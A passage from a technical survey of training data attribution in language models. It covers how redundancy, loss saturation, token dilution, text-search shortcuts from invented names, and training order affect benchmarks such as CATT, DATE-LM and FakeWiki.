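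Unlike in the toy model, documents in real training can reinforce one another. When Allen-Zhu and Li gave each person five shuffled biographies instead of one, accuracy rose from 4.4% to 96.6%. Five independent documents would have raised it to only about 20%. Removing one of a few sources can therefore matter more than the toy model predicts. The toy model is more accurate for facts that have more sources than are needed for the language model to learn them.

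### Group effects

A group effect is the change that results from removing several documents together. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, compared actual group effects with the sum of the influence scores of the group's members. For each of several datasets, they built 1,700 groups of similar training examples, each containing 0.25% to 25% of the data, and retrained a simple classifier without each group. The two rankings of the groups nearly matched, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99, but the sums usually underestimated the size of the effects. Koh and colleagues also constructed cases in which this agreement breaks down even for simple classifiers.

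Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, worked out exactly how large the underestimate is in linear regression when the training set contains $c$ identical copies of an example:

$$\frac{\text{effect of removing all } c \text{ copies}}{\text{effect of removing one copy}} = \frac{c\,(1-h)}{1-ch}$$

Here $h$ is the example's leverage, which measures how strongly the model's prediction for that example depends on its own label. The ratio is always greater than $c$. With ten copies and a leverage of 0.001, it is 10.1, so adding up the individual effects is nearly right. With a leverage of 0.09, it is 91. In the toy model above, it is 1,023. Leverage is high when little else in the data determines the prediction, which is probably more true of an arbitrary fact about one person than of a general pattern.

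Hu and colleagues also tested a partial remedy in which they removed the highest-scoring example, recalculated all the scores and repeated the process. Once one copy is gone, the scores of the remaining copies rise. This method finds influential groups better than a single ranking does, but it takes much more computation.

Another way to expose redundant sources is to train on random subsets of the data. If each subset keeps a random half of the corpus, some subsets contain only one or two of the ten documents, and each document matters more in those subsets. In the toy model, including a document raises recall by 0.0375 when averaged over the random halves, 38 times its leave-one-out effect. TRAK averages its scores over models trained on random subsets partly for this reason.

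### How scores divide the credit

Guu, Webson and colleagues (2023), in *Simfluence*, give an example of how redundancy and training order interact. Two documents each halve the model's loss on a query, so if the loss starts at 100, training on one and then the other lowers it to 50 and then 25. TracIn, if calculated at every training step, gives twice as much credit to whichever document came first. Calculating it at only a few saved checkpoints, as is usual, hides this difference because both documents are scored at the same checkpoints.

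Influence functions instead split the credit evenly among documents that teach the same thing. As Guu and colleagues point out, a hundred documents that teach something essential can then all rank below a single document that teaches something minor but unique. This causes no trouble for an injected fact with one source, but for a natural fact it favours unusual documents over the ones that state the fact.

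Guu and colleagues proposed predicting the whole course of training instead of giving each document one score. Their simulator models the loss on a query after step $t$ as

$$L_t = \alpha L_{t-1} + \beta$$

and learns from earlier training runs how much each training example contributes to $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Since $\alpha$ multiplies the current loss, a document has less effect when others have already lowered it. In fine-tuning experiments, the simulator's mean squared error was 75% lower than that of existing attribution methods. But it needs at least two recorded training steps on every example, and a separate simulator for every query, which makes it impractical for pretraining.

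### The CATT benchmark

Yu and colleagues released the Controlled Attribution Benchmark (CATT) in October 2026 to measure how redundancy affects attribution. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on two kinds of invented facts.

- Function bindings teach the model that an invented function returns the same invented value for every integer. The documents are about 140 words long and come in seven genres, such as tutorials, test suites and cheat sheets. A typical query is "The output of $f_7$(42) is", which should end in $v_7$. No document that teaches a function uses this phrasing or the input numbers in the queries.
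- Routing rules teach the model to send objects to one of two queues, Cedar or Birch, depending on one of four properties. For example, a suitcase with a red strap goes to Birch and any other suitcase goes to Cedar. Each document gives eight worked cases and states the rule. The queries use a new noun, such as "valise", and a combination of properties that no document contains.

The researchers varied the number of documents per fact from 1 to 50 and the number of facts from 25 to 100. For the functions, they also made versions with one distractor for every fact document. A distractor is a single line such as "The output of $g_7$(58) is $v_7$", which copies the wording and answer of a query but describes a different function.

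Each model trained for about 1,000 steps (twice as many with distractors), regardless of the number of documents. With 50 facts, a model read each document 200 times if there was one document per fact and four times if there were 50 per fact. Each fact came up about equally often either way, so the comparison varies how many documents share the credit for a fact.

The models mostly learned the functions. Without distractors, their accuracy averaged 89% with one document per fact and 100% with five or more. Accuracy on routing rules was close to chance with one document, 69% with three and 96% with 50, so the researchers started that test at three. The training also damaged other abilities, far more than ordinary pretraining does in teaching a model a few dozen facts. Accuracy on a benchmark of general knowledge and reasoning fell from 49.5% to 31.5% after training on functions and to 19.7%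 when the data included distractors.

### Recall as the sources multiply

CATT scores a method by recall@N, the share of a fact's $N$ documents that it ranks in its top $N$. With 50 facts, random ranking would score 2% however many documents there are. These are the scores on the functions, without distractors:

| Method | 1 document per fact | 5 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
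| TRAK with a wider projection | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| TrackStar | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Plain dot product of gradients | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

TRAK and EK-FAC both become less accurate as the number of documents per fact grows, but redundancy is not the only cause. TRAK's standard version compresses each gradient to 4,000 numbers. When Yu and colleagues kept about 127,000 instead, its recall with 50 documents per fact rose from 0.07 to 0.51. Much of the drop therefore comes from compression, which loses more detail as the number of documents grows. The plain dot product and TrackStar score poorly even with one document per fact, so redundancy cannot explain their low scores.

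Yu and colleagues conclude that the number of facts matters much less than the number of documents per fact. This is true of most methods but not of EK-FAC. With ten documents per fact, EK-FAC's recall fell from 0.67 to 0.22 when the number of facts rose from 50 to 100, a larger fall than 50-fold redundancy caused.

Distractors reduced recall more. TRAK's recall dropped to 0.01 or less at every number of documents, and EK-FAC's average fell from 0.59 to 0.06. BM25 still averaged 0.96, because it can find the documents by the name of the invented function. No gradient method exceeded 0.32 on the routing rules, where BM25 again scored 1.00.

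These scores measure entailment. By the logic of the toy model, a method that perfectly predicted the effect of deleting each document would give all 50 sources of a fact scores near zero, and might rank them badly. Low recall on highly redundant facts may therefore come partly from correctly estimating a small effect. Yu and colleagues did not retrain the CATT models without the documents, so the benchmark cannot show how much of the low recall this explains.

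### Saturation and the factor of 1 − p

A method can also miss a redundant source because the model already predicts the fact confidently. Akyürek and colleagues gave this saturation as a reason for TracIn's poor results on natural facts. They also suggested that the credit may be spread over so many similar sentences that each one's signal is weak. The two problems are related because the more documents state a fact, the sooner the model becomes confident of it, and the less any later document changes the model.

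The size of the effect follows from the loss. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives the correct next token. Its log-odds are

$$s = \log\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

The usual training loss, cross-entropy, can be written in terms of $s$:

$$L_{\text{CE}} = -\log p = \log(1+e^{-s}), \qquad \frac{dL_{\text{CE}}}{ds} = -\frac{e^{-s}}{1+e^{-s}} = -(1-p)$$

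An alternative loss is the negative log-odds, $L_{\text{NLO}} = -s$, whose slope is always −1. By the chain rule, the gradients of the two losses with respect to the model's parameters therefore point in the same direction and differ only in length:

$$\nabla L_{\text{CE}} = (1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{NLO}}$$

At $p = 0.5$, the cross-entropy gradient is half as long as the log-odds gradient. At $p = 0.99$ it is 100 times shorter, and at $p = 0.999$ it is 1,000 times shorter.

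This factor applies to the query and to every token of every training document. When a query has a one-token answer, the factor shrinks all the scores equally and leaves the ranking unchanged. Within a document, it changes which tokens dominate the gradient. A model that has learned a fact predicts the tokens that state it almost perfectly, so those tokens contribute almost nothing, while tokens that remain hard to predict contribute a lot.

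Yu and colleagues therefore calculated document gradients with the log-odds loss. Before the model learned the fact, $p$ was low and the factor was close to 1, so removing it roughly restores the weight those tokens had at the time. But the gradients still use the finished model's parameters, so the result is not a record of what happened during training.

### Token dilution

Token dilution is severe in CATT, where a function document has about 240 tokens and only a few state the value the function returns.

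The problem is worse for long documents, because averaging over every token dilutes a few high scores. Suppose that five tokens in a 240-token document each score 1 and the rest score 0, so the document's average is 0.02. A 12-token distractor with a single token scoring 1 averages 0.08 and ranks higher. If a method averages only the ten highest-scoring tokens, the document scores 0.5 and the distractor 0.1.

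TRAK has another problem with distractors because it multiplies each document's score by one minus the average probability of its tokens. In CATT, this weight was about 0.008 for the fact documents, which the model had memorized, and 0.17 to 0.20 for the distractors. A distractor therefore received more than 20 times the weight of a real source.

Yu and colleagues tested top-token scoring and the log-odds loss separately and together. These are average recalls over all numbers of documents per fact:

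| Setting and method | Cross-entropy, all tokens | Cross-entropy, top ten tokens | Log-odds, all tokens | Log-odds, top ten tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions, plain dot product | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Functions, EK-FAC | 0.59 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Functions with distractors, plain dot product | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| Functions with distractors, EK-FAC | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
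| Routing rules, plain dot product | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Routing rules, EK-FAC | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

Without distractors, the log-odds loss was enough to trace the functions. With distractors, the plain dot product also required summing the log-odds scores of all tokens instead of averaging them, which raised its recall from 0.05 to 0.85. Much of the remaining error therefore came from dividing by length. Across six methods and all three settings, the two changes together raised recall by 35 percentage points for TrackStar and up to 72 for the plain dot product.

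On the functions without distractors, the token for the correct value appeared in the top ten at 0.2 to 1.3 times its normal rate under cross-entropy and 5 to 11 times under log-odds. One document about a routing rule moved from 1,499th place out of 1,500 to 12th.

The changes did not help everywhere. TrackStar still recovered only 13% of the sources when there were distractors, possibly because its normalization favours short documents. The routing rules also remained difficult to trace. Their documents spread the relevant tokens over eight worked cases and a stated rule.

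### Removing natural sentences

Yu and colleagues then tested whether the changes also help on natural facts by repeating TRAK's removal test on FTRACE's Wikipedia sentences, with a new set of 50 facts. They removed the same number of top-ranked examples for every method, up to 11,522, the number labelled as stating the 50 facts. They compared the models retrained without those examples with models retrained on all the data.

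These are the falls in accuracy on the 50 facts, in percentage points, after the largest removal:

| Method | Original score | Log-odds, all tokens | Log-odds, top ten tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 8 | 40 | not possible |
| EK-FAC | 30 | 44 | 46 |
| Plain dot product | 7 | 22 | 23 |

Removing BM25's choices lowered accuracy by 15 points, but removing every labelled example lowered it by only 9. The log-odds loss therefore helped with natural facts as well as invented ones. Top-token scoring made little difference, changing the results under log-odds by at most six points. One likely reason is that FTRACE examples are short and the loss covers only the missing answer, so less irrelevant text dilutes the score.

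The removals with the log-odds loss also lowered accuracy on other facts with the same relations, by 8 to 15 points, so some of the removed examples must have taught the model how to answer a type of question. Accuracy on the 50 target facts fell about three times as much, and accuracy on facts with other relations changed by at most four points. These comparisons with other facts supply one of the two controls that TRAK's original test lacked, but the researchers did not add the other, removing a random set of examples.

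### Why TRAK's baseline fell from 34% to 8%

TRAK's original score lowered accuracy by 34% when it was first published and by 8 points here. Yu and colleagues list four differences between the experiments:

- They used one trained model to calculate the scores, where the original test averaged over ten models trained on random subsets.
- They left the formatting tokens around each answer out of the loss.
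- They removed 11,522 examples, compared with 17,914.
- They measured the fall from retrained control models, which answered about 86% of the 50 facts correctly, where the original test assumed 100%.

The change of control cannot explain most of the gap. In the original test, removing the examples BM25 chose lowered accuracy by 10 points from the assumed 100%. Unless removing them improved the model, retraining alone caused at most 10 points of any fall in that test. With those 10 points subtracted, TRAK's original result would still be at least 24 points, three times the new one.

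Yu and colleagues did not test the other three differences separately, but the number of models probably matters a great deal. On a small image-classification task, the correlation between TRAK's predictions and the results of retraining on random subsets was about 0.10 with one model and about 0.5 with 100. The rise from 8 to 40 points is therefore an improvement on a weak version of TRAK. The gain over the original 34% is smaller, although the new version removed a third fewer examples.

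The log-odds change also does not improve every measure of attribution. On the same image task, dropping the factor of $1-p$ from TRAK lowered the correlation from 0.50 to 0.39. The factor reduces the scores of examples the model has already learned. This seems to help predict the effect of removing random data, but it makes the redundant sources of a fact harder to find.

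## Invented names and template phrasing as shortcuts for text search

BM25 found every source of CATT's invented functions because, as Yu and colleagues point out, each function's unique name leads to the documents that teach it. The names of most invented people and places offer the same shortcut. BM25 would return the same ranking even if the model had never trained on those documents, so its high score doesn't show what the model learned.

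### The weight of a unique name

In the common version of BM25 that Chang and colleagues compared with TrackStar, the score of a document $d$ for a query $q$ is

$$\text{BM25}(q,d) = \sum_{w \in q} \ln\left(1 + \frac{N - n_w + 0.5}{n_w + 0.5}\right) \cdot \frac{f_w}{f_w + k_1\left(1 - b + b\,\frac{|d|}{\ell}\right)}$$

$N$ is the number of documents in the corpus, $n_w$ is the number that contain the word $w$, and $f_w$ is the number of times $w$ appears in document $d$. The length of $d$ is $|d|$, and the average document length is $\ell$. The constants $k_1$ and $b$ are often set to 1.2 and 0.75. The logarithm is the weight of the word, and the fraction after it rises towards 1 as the word appears more often in $d$.

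Suppose a corpus of a million documents includes one about an invented sculptor called Quellmark, and the query is "Quellmark was born in the city of".

| Word | Documents that contain it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Quellmark | 1 | 13.41 |
| born | 50,000 | 3.00 |
| city | 100,000 | 2.30 |
| was | 500,000 | 0.69 |
| in | 800,000 | 0.22 |
| of | 800,000 | 0.22 |
| the | 900,000 | 0.11 |

The surname has about twice the weight of the other six words combined. In a document of average length, a word that appears once contributes 0.45 times its weight, so the Quellmark document scores 6.10 for the surname alone. A document that contains the six other words but not the surname scores 2.97, and would score only 5.84 if it used each of them ten times. The Quellmark document therefore ranks first even if it never mentions her birthplace. Redundancy does not remove the shortcut, because the weight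 of the surname falls only to 9.89 if fifty documents name her.

Gradient methods can benefit from the same match, especially if they use the embedding layer, as the best version of TracIn did in the tests by Akyürek and colleagues. Researchers could check for this by scoring the documents with a copy of the model that has not trained on them. If a method finds the sources equally well with that copy, it is matching text rather than measuring what the model learned.

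### Phrasing that matches without the fact

Real names are rarely unique, so the rest of the query matters more. Suppose the query is "Anna Leighton was born in the city of". Suppose also that 5,000 documents contain "Anna" (weight 5.30) and 500 contain "Leighton" (weight 7.60). One document opens with "Anna Leighton (York, 1902 – Leeds, 1971)", which gives her birthplace in the style of an encyclopedia. Another contains "James Leighton was born in the city of Derby". If both are of average length, the first scores 5.86 and the second 6.43. The wrong document ranks higher because its wording is closer to the query.

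*FTRACE* queries come from templates, so this can happen often. *FASTTRACK* (2024), a paper on fact tracing, gives the example of a text search for "Alloy Digital's network has a monthly reach of more than 100 million unique visitors." BM25's first result supported the statement, its second contradicted it and its third was unrelated.

Shared phrasing also misleads gradient methods. When Chang and colleagues estimated TrackStar's Hessian correction from the training passages alone, many queries retrieved the same passages, which mostly imitated the wording of the query template. They therefore mixed in a second matrix, estimated from the queries:

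$$R = \lambda R_{\text{queries}} + (1-\lambda) R_{\text{training}}$$

They set $\lambda$ to 0.90 for Wikipedia sentences and 0.99 for web passages, which reduced the weight of about the 1,000 strongest gradient components. Some template matches probably remain in any such ranking. In experiments by Sindlinger and colleagues, 4% to 9% of the top ten sentences that K-FAC retrieved stated the right relation but with a different answer, such as a sentence calling another city the capital of Germany. Another 2% to 13% contained a phrase like "capital of" but neither entity.

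A shared answer can cause similar errors. *FASTTRACK* suggests that gradient methods fail on the query "Comptroller of Maryland is a legal term in ___" because training examples with the same missing word have similar gradients, whatever their topic.

On ordinary text, the documents closest to a prompt in wording only partly overlap with those ranked as most influential. Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*, ranked 100,000 training documents for each of 100 general prompts, once with BM25 and once with EK-FAC. For a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the two top-100 lists shared 11% of their documents, compared with 0.1% for unrelated rankings. With a plain gradient score instead of EK-FAC, the overlap was 1%. For a prompt about opening locked doors, a document about Scrum, a project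 management method, ranked third with BM25 and 9,772nd with EK-FAC.

Anders and colleagues did not retrain any model, so they cannot tell which ranking is more accurate. But the two rankings agree far more when the fact involves an invented name than they do on ordinary text, because the documents from which a model could have learned the fact are the same ones that contain the name.

### Swapped answers in DATE-LM

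Jiao and colleagues designed the factual task in DATE-LM to keep word overlap from serving as a shortcut. They started with short factual prompts and chose 20 pairs of answers, such as Microsoft and Google, piano and guitar, or Rome and Moscow. They replaced the first answer with the second in half of the training examples that had it. Adding 3,000 irrelevant facts brought the training set to 5,473 examples. They held out a tenth of the original examples as test prompts and traced only those for which the fine-tuned model gave the altered answer in all five attempts.

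One altered training example says that caciocavallo, an Italian cheese, was created in Canada. When a test prompt asks where Pietro Ferrero died, the model also answers "Canada". The cheese example does not mention Ferrero, so it does not entail this answer. The model has generalized from a pattern in which Canada replaces Italy, and the sources are apparently all the examples with that replacement. Text search can no longer use the name as a clue, but the task has changed from tracing a fact to tracing a pattern of errors.

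Jiao and colleagues also ran the same methods on 285 real facts from FTRACE, each with ten supporting examples. These are the recalls at 50:

| Model | Method | Swapped answers | FTRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | BM25 | 0.305 | 0.780 |
| | Similarity of internal states | 0.376 | 0.120 |
| | Gradient similarity | 0.493 | 0.226 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | BM25 | 0.236 | 0.858 |
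| | Similarity of internal states | 0.552 | 0.450 |
| | Gradient similarity | 0.584 | 0.129 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | BM25 | 0.313 | 0.866 |
| | Similarity of internal states | 0.625 | 0.370 |
| | Gradient similarity | 0.626 | 0.257 |

BM25 leads by a wide margin on FTRACE and comes last on the swapped answers. Jiao and colleagues attribute the reversal to the loss of word overlap. That probably explains much of BM25's fall, but it does not explain why gradient similarity more than doubled, and several other things changed:

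- The number of sources per query rose from 10 to an average of about 60. With 60 sources, a list of 50 can recover at most about 80% of them, so the scores for swapped answers are closer to their ceiling than they look.
- The fine-tuned models learned the altered answers from the new examples. The larger models probably knew many of the FTRACE facts already, which leaves less for a gradient method to detect.
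- The FTRACE prompts asked the models to fill in a blank, a format that Jiao and colleagues adapted from a benchmark for another kind of model. The swapped prompts are unfinished sentences, which suit these models better.
- The number of queries fell for the smaller models. Pythia gave the altered answer to only 9.1% of the held-out prompts, or about 25 prompts if the held-out set had about 275.

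BM25 also has some useful clues after the swap. Its mean reciprocal rank with Pythia was 0.771 on the swapped answers and 0.680 on FTRACE, so it was better at placing one source near the top when the names did not match, partly because there were more sources to find. The altered answer may also be a clue, since a search for "Canada" finds examples that contain the word.

Jiao and colleagues' retraining results are better evidence that word overlap and influence differ. On FTRACE with the 8-billion-parameter Llama, BM25 recovered 87% of the labelled sources, while LESS, a gradient method designed to select fine-tuning data, recovered 4%. But when the researchers removed each method's top ten examples and retrained the model, it answered 39% of the prompts correctly without BM25's examples and 29% without LESS's. Both smaller models showed the same pattern.

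On the swapped answers, gradient similarity and similarity of internal states had almost the same recall with this model, at 0.626 and 0.625. Removing the examples chosen by gradient similarity cut the rate of altered answers to 1%, while removing those chosen by similarity of internal states left it at 20%, and removing BM25's left it at 27%. A plain dot product of gradients did worse than all three, leaving the rate at 33%. Neither experiment included the removal of random examples, so only the differences between methods are informative.

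### Reworded articles and disguised questions in FakeWiki

Li and colleagues tried to weaken the shortcut in both the documents and the questions. FakeWiki, the benchmark in their DataDignity paper, starts from the 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles on which they continued the pretraining of nine open models. Three language models wrote the articles, and each article has five short questions. The corpus also contains new versions of each article:

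- Paraphrases keep the facts and change the wording and structure.
- "Retro-generated" documents hide the answers in an article on an unrelated topic. The instructions suggest a footnote, a caption or even an acrostic, and ask that a keyword search for the original wording should fail.
- "Anti-documents" keep the topic's name and as much of the wording as possible, but change or delete the facts so that none of the five questions has an answer.

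Paraphrases and retro-generated documents count as valid sources, and anti-documents never do. Some of these labels are questionable. The prompt for retro-generated documents requires the meaning of each answer but prohibits any mention of the question. If the answer is a year, the document may contain that year without connecting it to the invented topic, and so not entail the fact.

The questions come in five forms. One is plain, one is written in a role, for example as a memo from a historian, and one follows unrelated filler sentences. An "obfuscated" question replaces at least half of the important words with unrelated ones and adds a list of the substitutions. An "indirect" question hides the original in something like a riddle or a short allegory.

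Li and colleagues compared eleven search methods with two of their own. SteerFuse combines text search with a measure of whether a document's internal representation points towards the words of the answer. ScoringModel is a small network trained to match responses to their sources, with anti-documents among the wrong choices. It was tested on articles held out from its training. Averaged over all models and question forms, recall at 10 was 37.3% for the best of the eleven search methods, 42.3% for SteerFuse and 52.2% for ScoringModel.

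These averages probably understate text search. MiniLM, a small model that represents texts as vectors, is the text-search part of SteerFuse and supplies most of its strength. For five of the nine models, the two methods placed a valid source first about equally often on plain questions. For the other four, MiniLM's score was almost exactly a fifth of SteerFuse's, such as 11.5% against 57.7% for Mistral. A factor of five would arise if each article had five valid versions and the lower figures recorded the share of them found, instead of whether the search found any. The averages below therefore cover only the five models without this discrepancy. They show recall at 10, in percent:

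| Form of question | MiniLM, answer only | MiniLM, question and answer | SteerFuse | ScoringModel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23.2 | 68.7 | 69.0 | 77.1 |
| Role-play | 20.6 | 47.1 | 47.6 | 62.5 |
| Filler text | 33.3 | 46.5 | 48.2 | 60.3 |
| Obfuscated | 43.4 | 15.8 | 25.3 | 42.1 |
| Indirect | 12.4 | 14.1 | 14.6 | 18.0 |

On plain questions, searching with the question worked three times as well as searching with the answer alone, probably because the question usually names the topic. Role-play and filler text each lowered recall by about 22 points, and the two heavier forms of obfuscation lowered it by more than 50. But on obfuscated questions, searching with only the model's answer did as well as ScoringModel. Every method failed on indirect questions, perhaps partly because the models misunderstood them. If a model's answer is a poor guess, no document supports it.

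The effect of the rewordings and anti-documents is harder to judge because they are present in every condition. The rewordings may even help a search, because finding any valid version counts as success. A search that matches only the topic still succeeds unless anti-documents push every valid version out of the top ten, and a few per article cannot do that. Anti-documents matter more when only the first result counts. MiniLM placed a valid source first for 48% of plain questions and in the top ten for 69%, and anti-documents may account for some of the difference.

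FakeWiki also does not test BM25. The only word-matching method among the eleven is MinHash, which never exceeded 0.5%. MinHash estimates what share of all the text fragments in two texts appears in both. If a question and its answer have 20 different words and an article has 300, that share is at most 7% even when the article contains all 20. BM25 avoids this problem because it gives extra weight to a rare name and ignores most of the article's other words. MinHash's failure is therefore not evidence that FakeWiki has removed the shortcut.

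### Remedies that keep the text natural

Disguising the questions does not change the injected documents, so they remain as natural as before, but it makes the questions unlike anything a researcher would ask about a natural fact. Role-play and filler are mild enough to be realistic, but text search can still find nearly half of the sources with these disguises.

Changing the documents can make them less natural without removing the shortcut for text search. FTRACE's synthetic half spells each numbered entity in four ways that don't resemble ordinary text, yet BM25 scored higher there than on Wikipedia sentences. CATT's distractors also hardly affected BM25. DATE-LM swaps in real names that appear in many examples, which is more natural, but this produces contradictory facts, which the smaller models rarely adopted.

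Sindlinger and colleagues instead remove the clue through the scoring, by contrasting a true statement with a false one. For "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany", "Paris" adds the same amount to both BM25 scores and cancels out. BM25 did worse than the gradient methods on facts under this rule, but it did much better when the researchers ranked sentences by the true statement alone. The contrast removes too much, though, because BM25 can then match only the answer, so a sentence that mentions France but not Paris scores as well as one that mentions both.

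A better remedy, based on anti-documents, would be to give invented people ordinary names and write many pages that mention them without stating the fact under test. Natural corpora likewise contain many pages that mention a person without giving a birthplace. Independently written pages would also be more natural than FakeWiki's edited copies. However, if the names are ordinary, a model may answer some questions correctly without the injected documents, as in the cross-lingual experiments. Researchers could train a twin model without the injected pages to measure how much of a later score comes from guessing or from real people with the same names.

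Removing all word overlap would also make injected text unnatural. BM25 did well on the real facts that Chang and colleagues traced, which involved no invented names. People who write about a real fact usually name its subject, and so do researchers who ask about it. Injected text would resemble natural text most closely in this respect if BM25 found the sources of both about equally well in the same corpus. Researchers could run that comparison before testing any attribution method, and because BM25 takes little compute, they could rewrite the injected documents until the two scores match.

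## When a fact is injected, and the bias towards recent documents

Injected and natural documents usually differ in when the model is trained on them, even if text search finds both equally well. FTRACE, CATT and DATE-LM fine-tune an already trained model on their facts, and FakeWiki continues the model's pretraining, so the injected documents come last in training. TOFU and MUSE, two benchmarks for methods that make a model unlearn chosen text, also rely on fine-tuning. The documents behind a natural fact can appear at any point in a training run of hundreds of thousands of steps.

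### Forgetting, learning rates and the final checkpoint

Timing affects attribution in three ways. The simplest is that a model has had less time to forget text it was trained on recently. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured this on ordinary pretraining text in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, as a way to prove that one model derives from another. Developers shuffle their corpora, so a passage's place in the training order is unrelated to its content. The researchers took up to a million random 64-token passages from the training data of Pythia and OLMo models and compared the likelihood the model gave each passage with its place in the order.

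Passages seen later in training had higher likelihoods. The rank correlation was only between 0.001 and 0.1, but it was clear over so many passages, and a model trained independently on a different order showed almost none. The order of the first pass through the corpus was still detectable in one OLMo model after another 544 billion tokens of training, and in a second after another 2.3 trillion. Being recent helps an average passage only a little, but it probably helps an injected fact much more, because the model trains on the fact's documents many times just before training stops.

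The learning rate also matters. It usually falls during pretraining, so an early document moves the parameters further than the same document would later. Chang, Park and colleagues found that, at the same learning rate, an encounter with a passage had about the same effect at every stage of OLMo's pretraining. Later steps also overwrite less when the learning rate is low, which may be why Gottesman and colleagues' model learned the most facts at the end of its run. Researchers who fine-tune a finished model choose a new learning rate, which may be very different from the one used when the model learned its natural facts.

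The remaining effect comes from the scoring method. A score calculated only at the final checkpoint does not depend on when the model read a document. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) points out that influence functions, for example, give identical documents the same score wherever they fall in the training order.

Suppose the gradients of two documents each have a dot product of 0.5 with the query's gradient, both when the model trains on them and at the final checkpoint. The model trains on the first document early, at a learning rate of 0.001, and on the second at the very last step, at a learning rate of 0.00001. TracIn, calculated at every step, gives the first a score of 0.0005 and the second 0.000005, a 100-fold difference. A dot product at the final checkpoint gives both a score of 0.5, as does TracIn without the learning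 rate, which Akyürek and colleagues used. None of these scores accounts for what the model forgot between the two documents.

### Following a document's effect through the run

To include forgetting, a method has to follow a document's effect through every later step. If the model had not trained on document $z$ at step $s$, its parameters after that step would differ by $\eta_s \nabla L(z,\theta_s)$. This small shift changes the gradient at the next step, and so on. To a first approximation, step $k$ multiplies the shift by $I - \eta_k H_k$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $H_k$ is the Hessian of the loss on that step's batch. The removal therefore raises the query's loss at the final step $T$ by about

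$$\eta_s\, \nabla L(q,\theta_T)^{\top} \left[\prod_{k=s+1}^{T-1} (I - \eta_k H_k)\right] \nabla L(z,\theta_s)$$

Without the product in the middle, this is almost the TracIn score for a single step. The product shrinks the shift most in directions where the later batches have high curvature, that is, where later text strongly constrains the same predictions.

Suppose the two documents in the example above are 10,000 steps apart and the learning rate averages 0.0005 over those steps. If the curvature in the relevant direction is $h$, the share of the first document's effect that remains is about $e^{-0.0005 \times 10{,}000 \times h}$, or $e^{-5h}$.

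| Score | Early document | Last document |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product at the final checkpoint | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| TracIn | 0.0005 | 0.000005 |
| Full path, $h = 0.1$ | 0.0003 | 0.000005 |
| Full path, $h = 1$ | 0.0000034 | 0.000005 |

With low curvature, the early document still has about 60 times the effect of the last one, but with high curvature it has less. Their relative effect depends on everything the model read in between, which the simpler scores leave out.

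The Hessians of a large model are too big for this product to be calculated exactly. SOURCE (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) divides the training run into a few segments and treats the Hessian as constant within each. A segment of $K$ steps then needs only one factor, $e^{-K\eta H}$.

Wang and colleagues instead approximate each Hessian by the gradients of the documents in that batch. If $g(z)$ is the gradient of document $z$ when the model trained on it, they define the document's "data value embedding" as

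$$v(z) = \eta_s \left[\, g(z) - \sum_{t>s}\ \sum_{z' \in B_t} \big(g(z')\cdot g(z)\big)\, v(z') \right]$$

where $B_t$ is the batch at step $t$. The document's score for a query is the dot product of $v(z)$ with the query's gradient at the end of training. Each embedding depends only on later documents, so the method saves compressed gradients during training and then works backwards from the last step. With a 410-million-parameter model, it processed 668 documents per second, compared with 42 for an efficient version of influence functions.

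In the formula, every later document with a similar gradient lowers the score of $z$. Wang and colleagues distinguish this from forgetting. The model may retain what it learned from $z$, but it has since learned the same thing from later documents, so $z$ no longer matters. The only source of an injected fact loses little credit this way, while an early page about Curie's birthplace could lose nearly all of its credit.

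Following the full path also corrects TracIn's bias in Guu and colleagues' example of two documents that each halve the loss. It gives the documents equal credit, because the second also halves the effect of the first. This matches retraining, where removing either document has the same result.

Wang and colleagues checked the method against real removals by training a small classifier of handwritten digits, then leaving out one training image at a time and retraining with the same batch order. Their scores had a high rank correlation with the true effects, while influence function scores had a very weak one. Influence functions give an image the same score whether it is removed from only the last training pass or from every pass, although the two removals have different effects.

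### When training data matters most

Wang and colleagues then calculated the average score of each batch in a 410-million-parameter Pythia model that they trained on 1% of the Pile, a public text corpus. Influence on the final model was very high briefly at the start, stayed low for a long stretch, and then rose gradually until the end. They attribute the early peak to the large gradients of an untrained model. The later rise occurs because batches nearer the end are followed by fewer similar documents that could make them redundant.

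They tested this pattern by selecting training batches at different times, choosing those whose gradients matched the gradients of a validation set. Doing this at every step takes a lot of computation. Selecting only in the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000 worked almost as well as selecting throughout, with less than a fifth of the computation. Selecting only in the opening period, less than 4% of the run, gave about half of the improvement.

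These results concern general predictive ability, and a document that helps a model learn grammar in its first hundred steps may teach it no lasting facts. The researchers also divided each batch's score by its learning rate, so the curve shows the effect of timing but not of step size. Finally, they applied a formula for plain gradient descent to a model trained with Adam, which rescales each update.

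Leybzon and Kervadec (2024), in *Learning, Forgetting, Remembering*, found a similar pattern in verbatim memorization. Models memorized the largest share of examples early in training and at the very end, and the smallest share midway. They kept most of what they had memorized early, but sometimes forgot later examples and memorized them again. A bias towards recent documents may therefore not hold for the first few documents a model is trained on.

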